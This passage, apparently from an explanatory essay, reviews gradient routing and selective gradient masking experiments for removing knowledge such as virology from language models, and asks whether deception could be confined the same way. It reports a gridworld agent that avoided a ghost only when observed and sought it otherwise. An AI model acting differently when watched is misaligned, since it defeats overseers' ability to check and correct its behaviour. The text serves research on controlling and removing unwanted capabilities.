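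They then tried to confine knowledge of virology in a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. At first, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on biology papers (by 1.69). After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two of the papers, the increases were 0.03 on ordinary text and 0.18 on biology papers. The deletion had therefore removed something specific to biology, though much of the ability came back quickly.

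In December 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues published a successor called selective gradient masking. They used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a conventional unlearning method.

None of these experiments confined deception, although Cloud and colleagues mention the capacity for it as something developers might want to control. In their closest experiment, an agent moved around a small grid and could reach a diamond or a ghost. The trainers wanted it to reach the diamond, but they could see which one it had reached only in some rounds, and the agent could tell which rounds those were. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when the trainers could see and to head for nearby ghosts when they couldn't. With gradient routing, each goal had its own expert, and the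 researchers could switch off the ghost expert.

An important fear about deceptive models is that they will behave well only when observed. But the agent had no listener to mislead, and the two goals were easy to label whenever the trainers could see the outcome. Labelling lies in a language model's training data would be much harder. The sentence "I never received the letter" looks the same whether it is true or false, and developers cannot check most such statements. Labels based on the text would mainly pick out stories and articles about deception. The neurons trained on them would probably contain the concept of deception, but deleting them might impair the model's understanding of crime novels without stopping it from lying.
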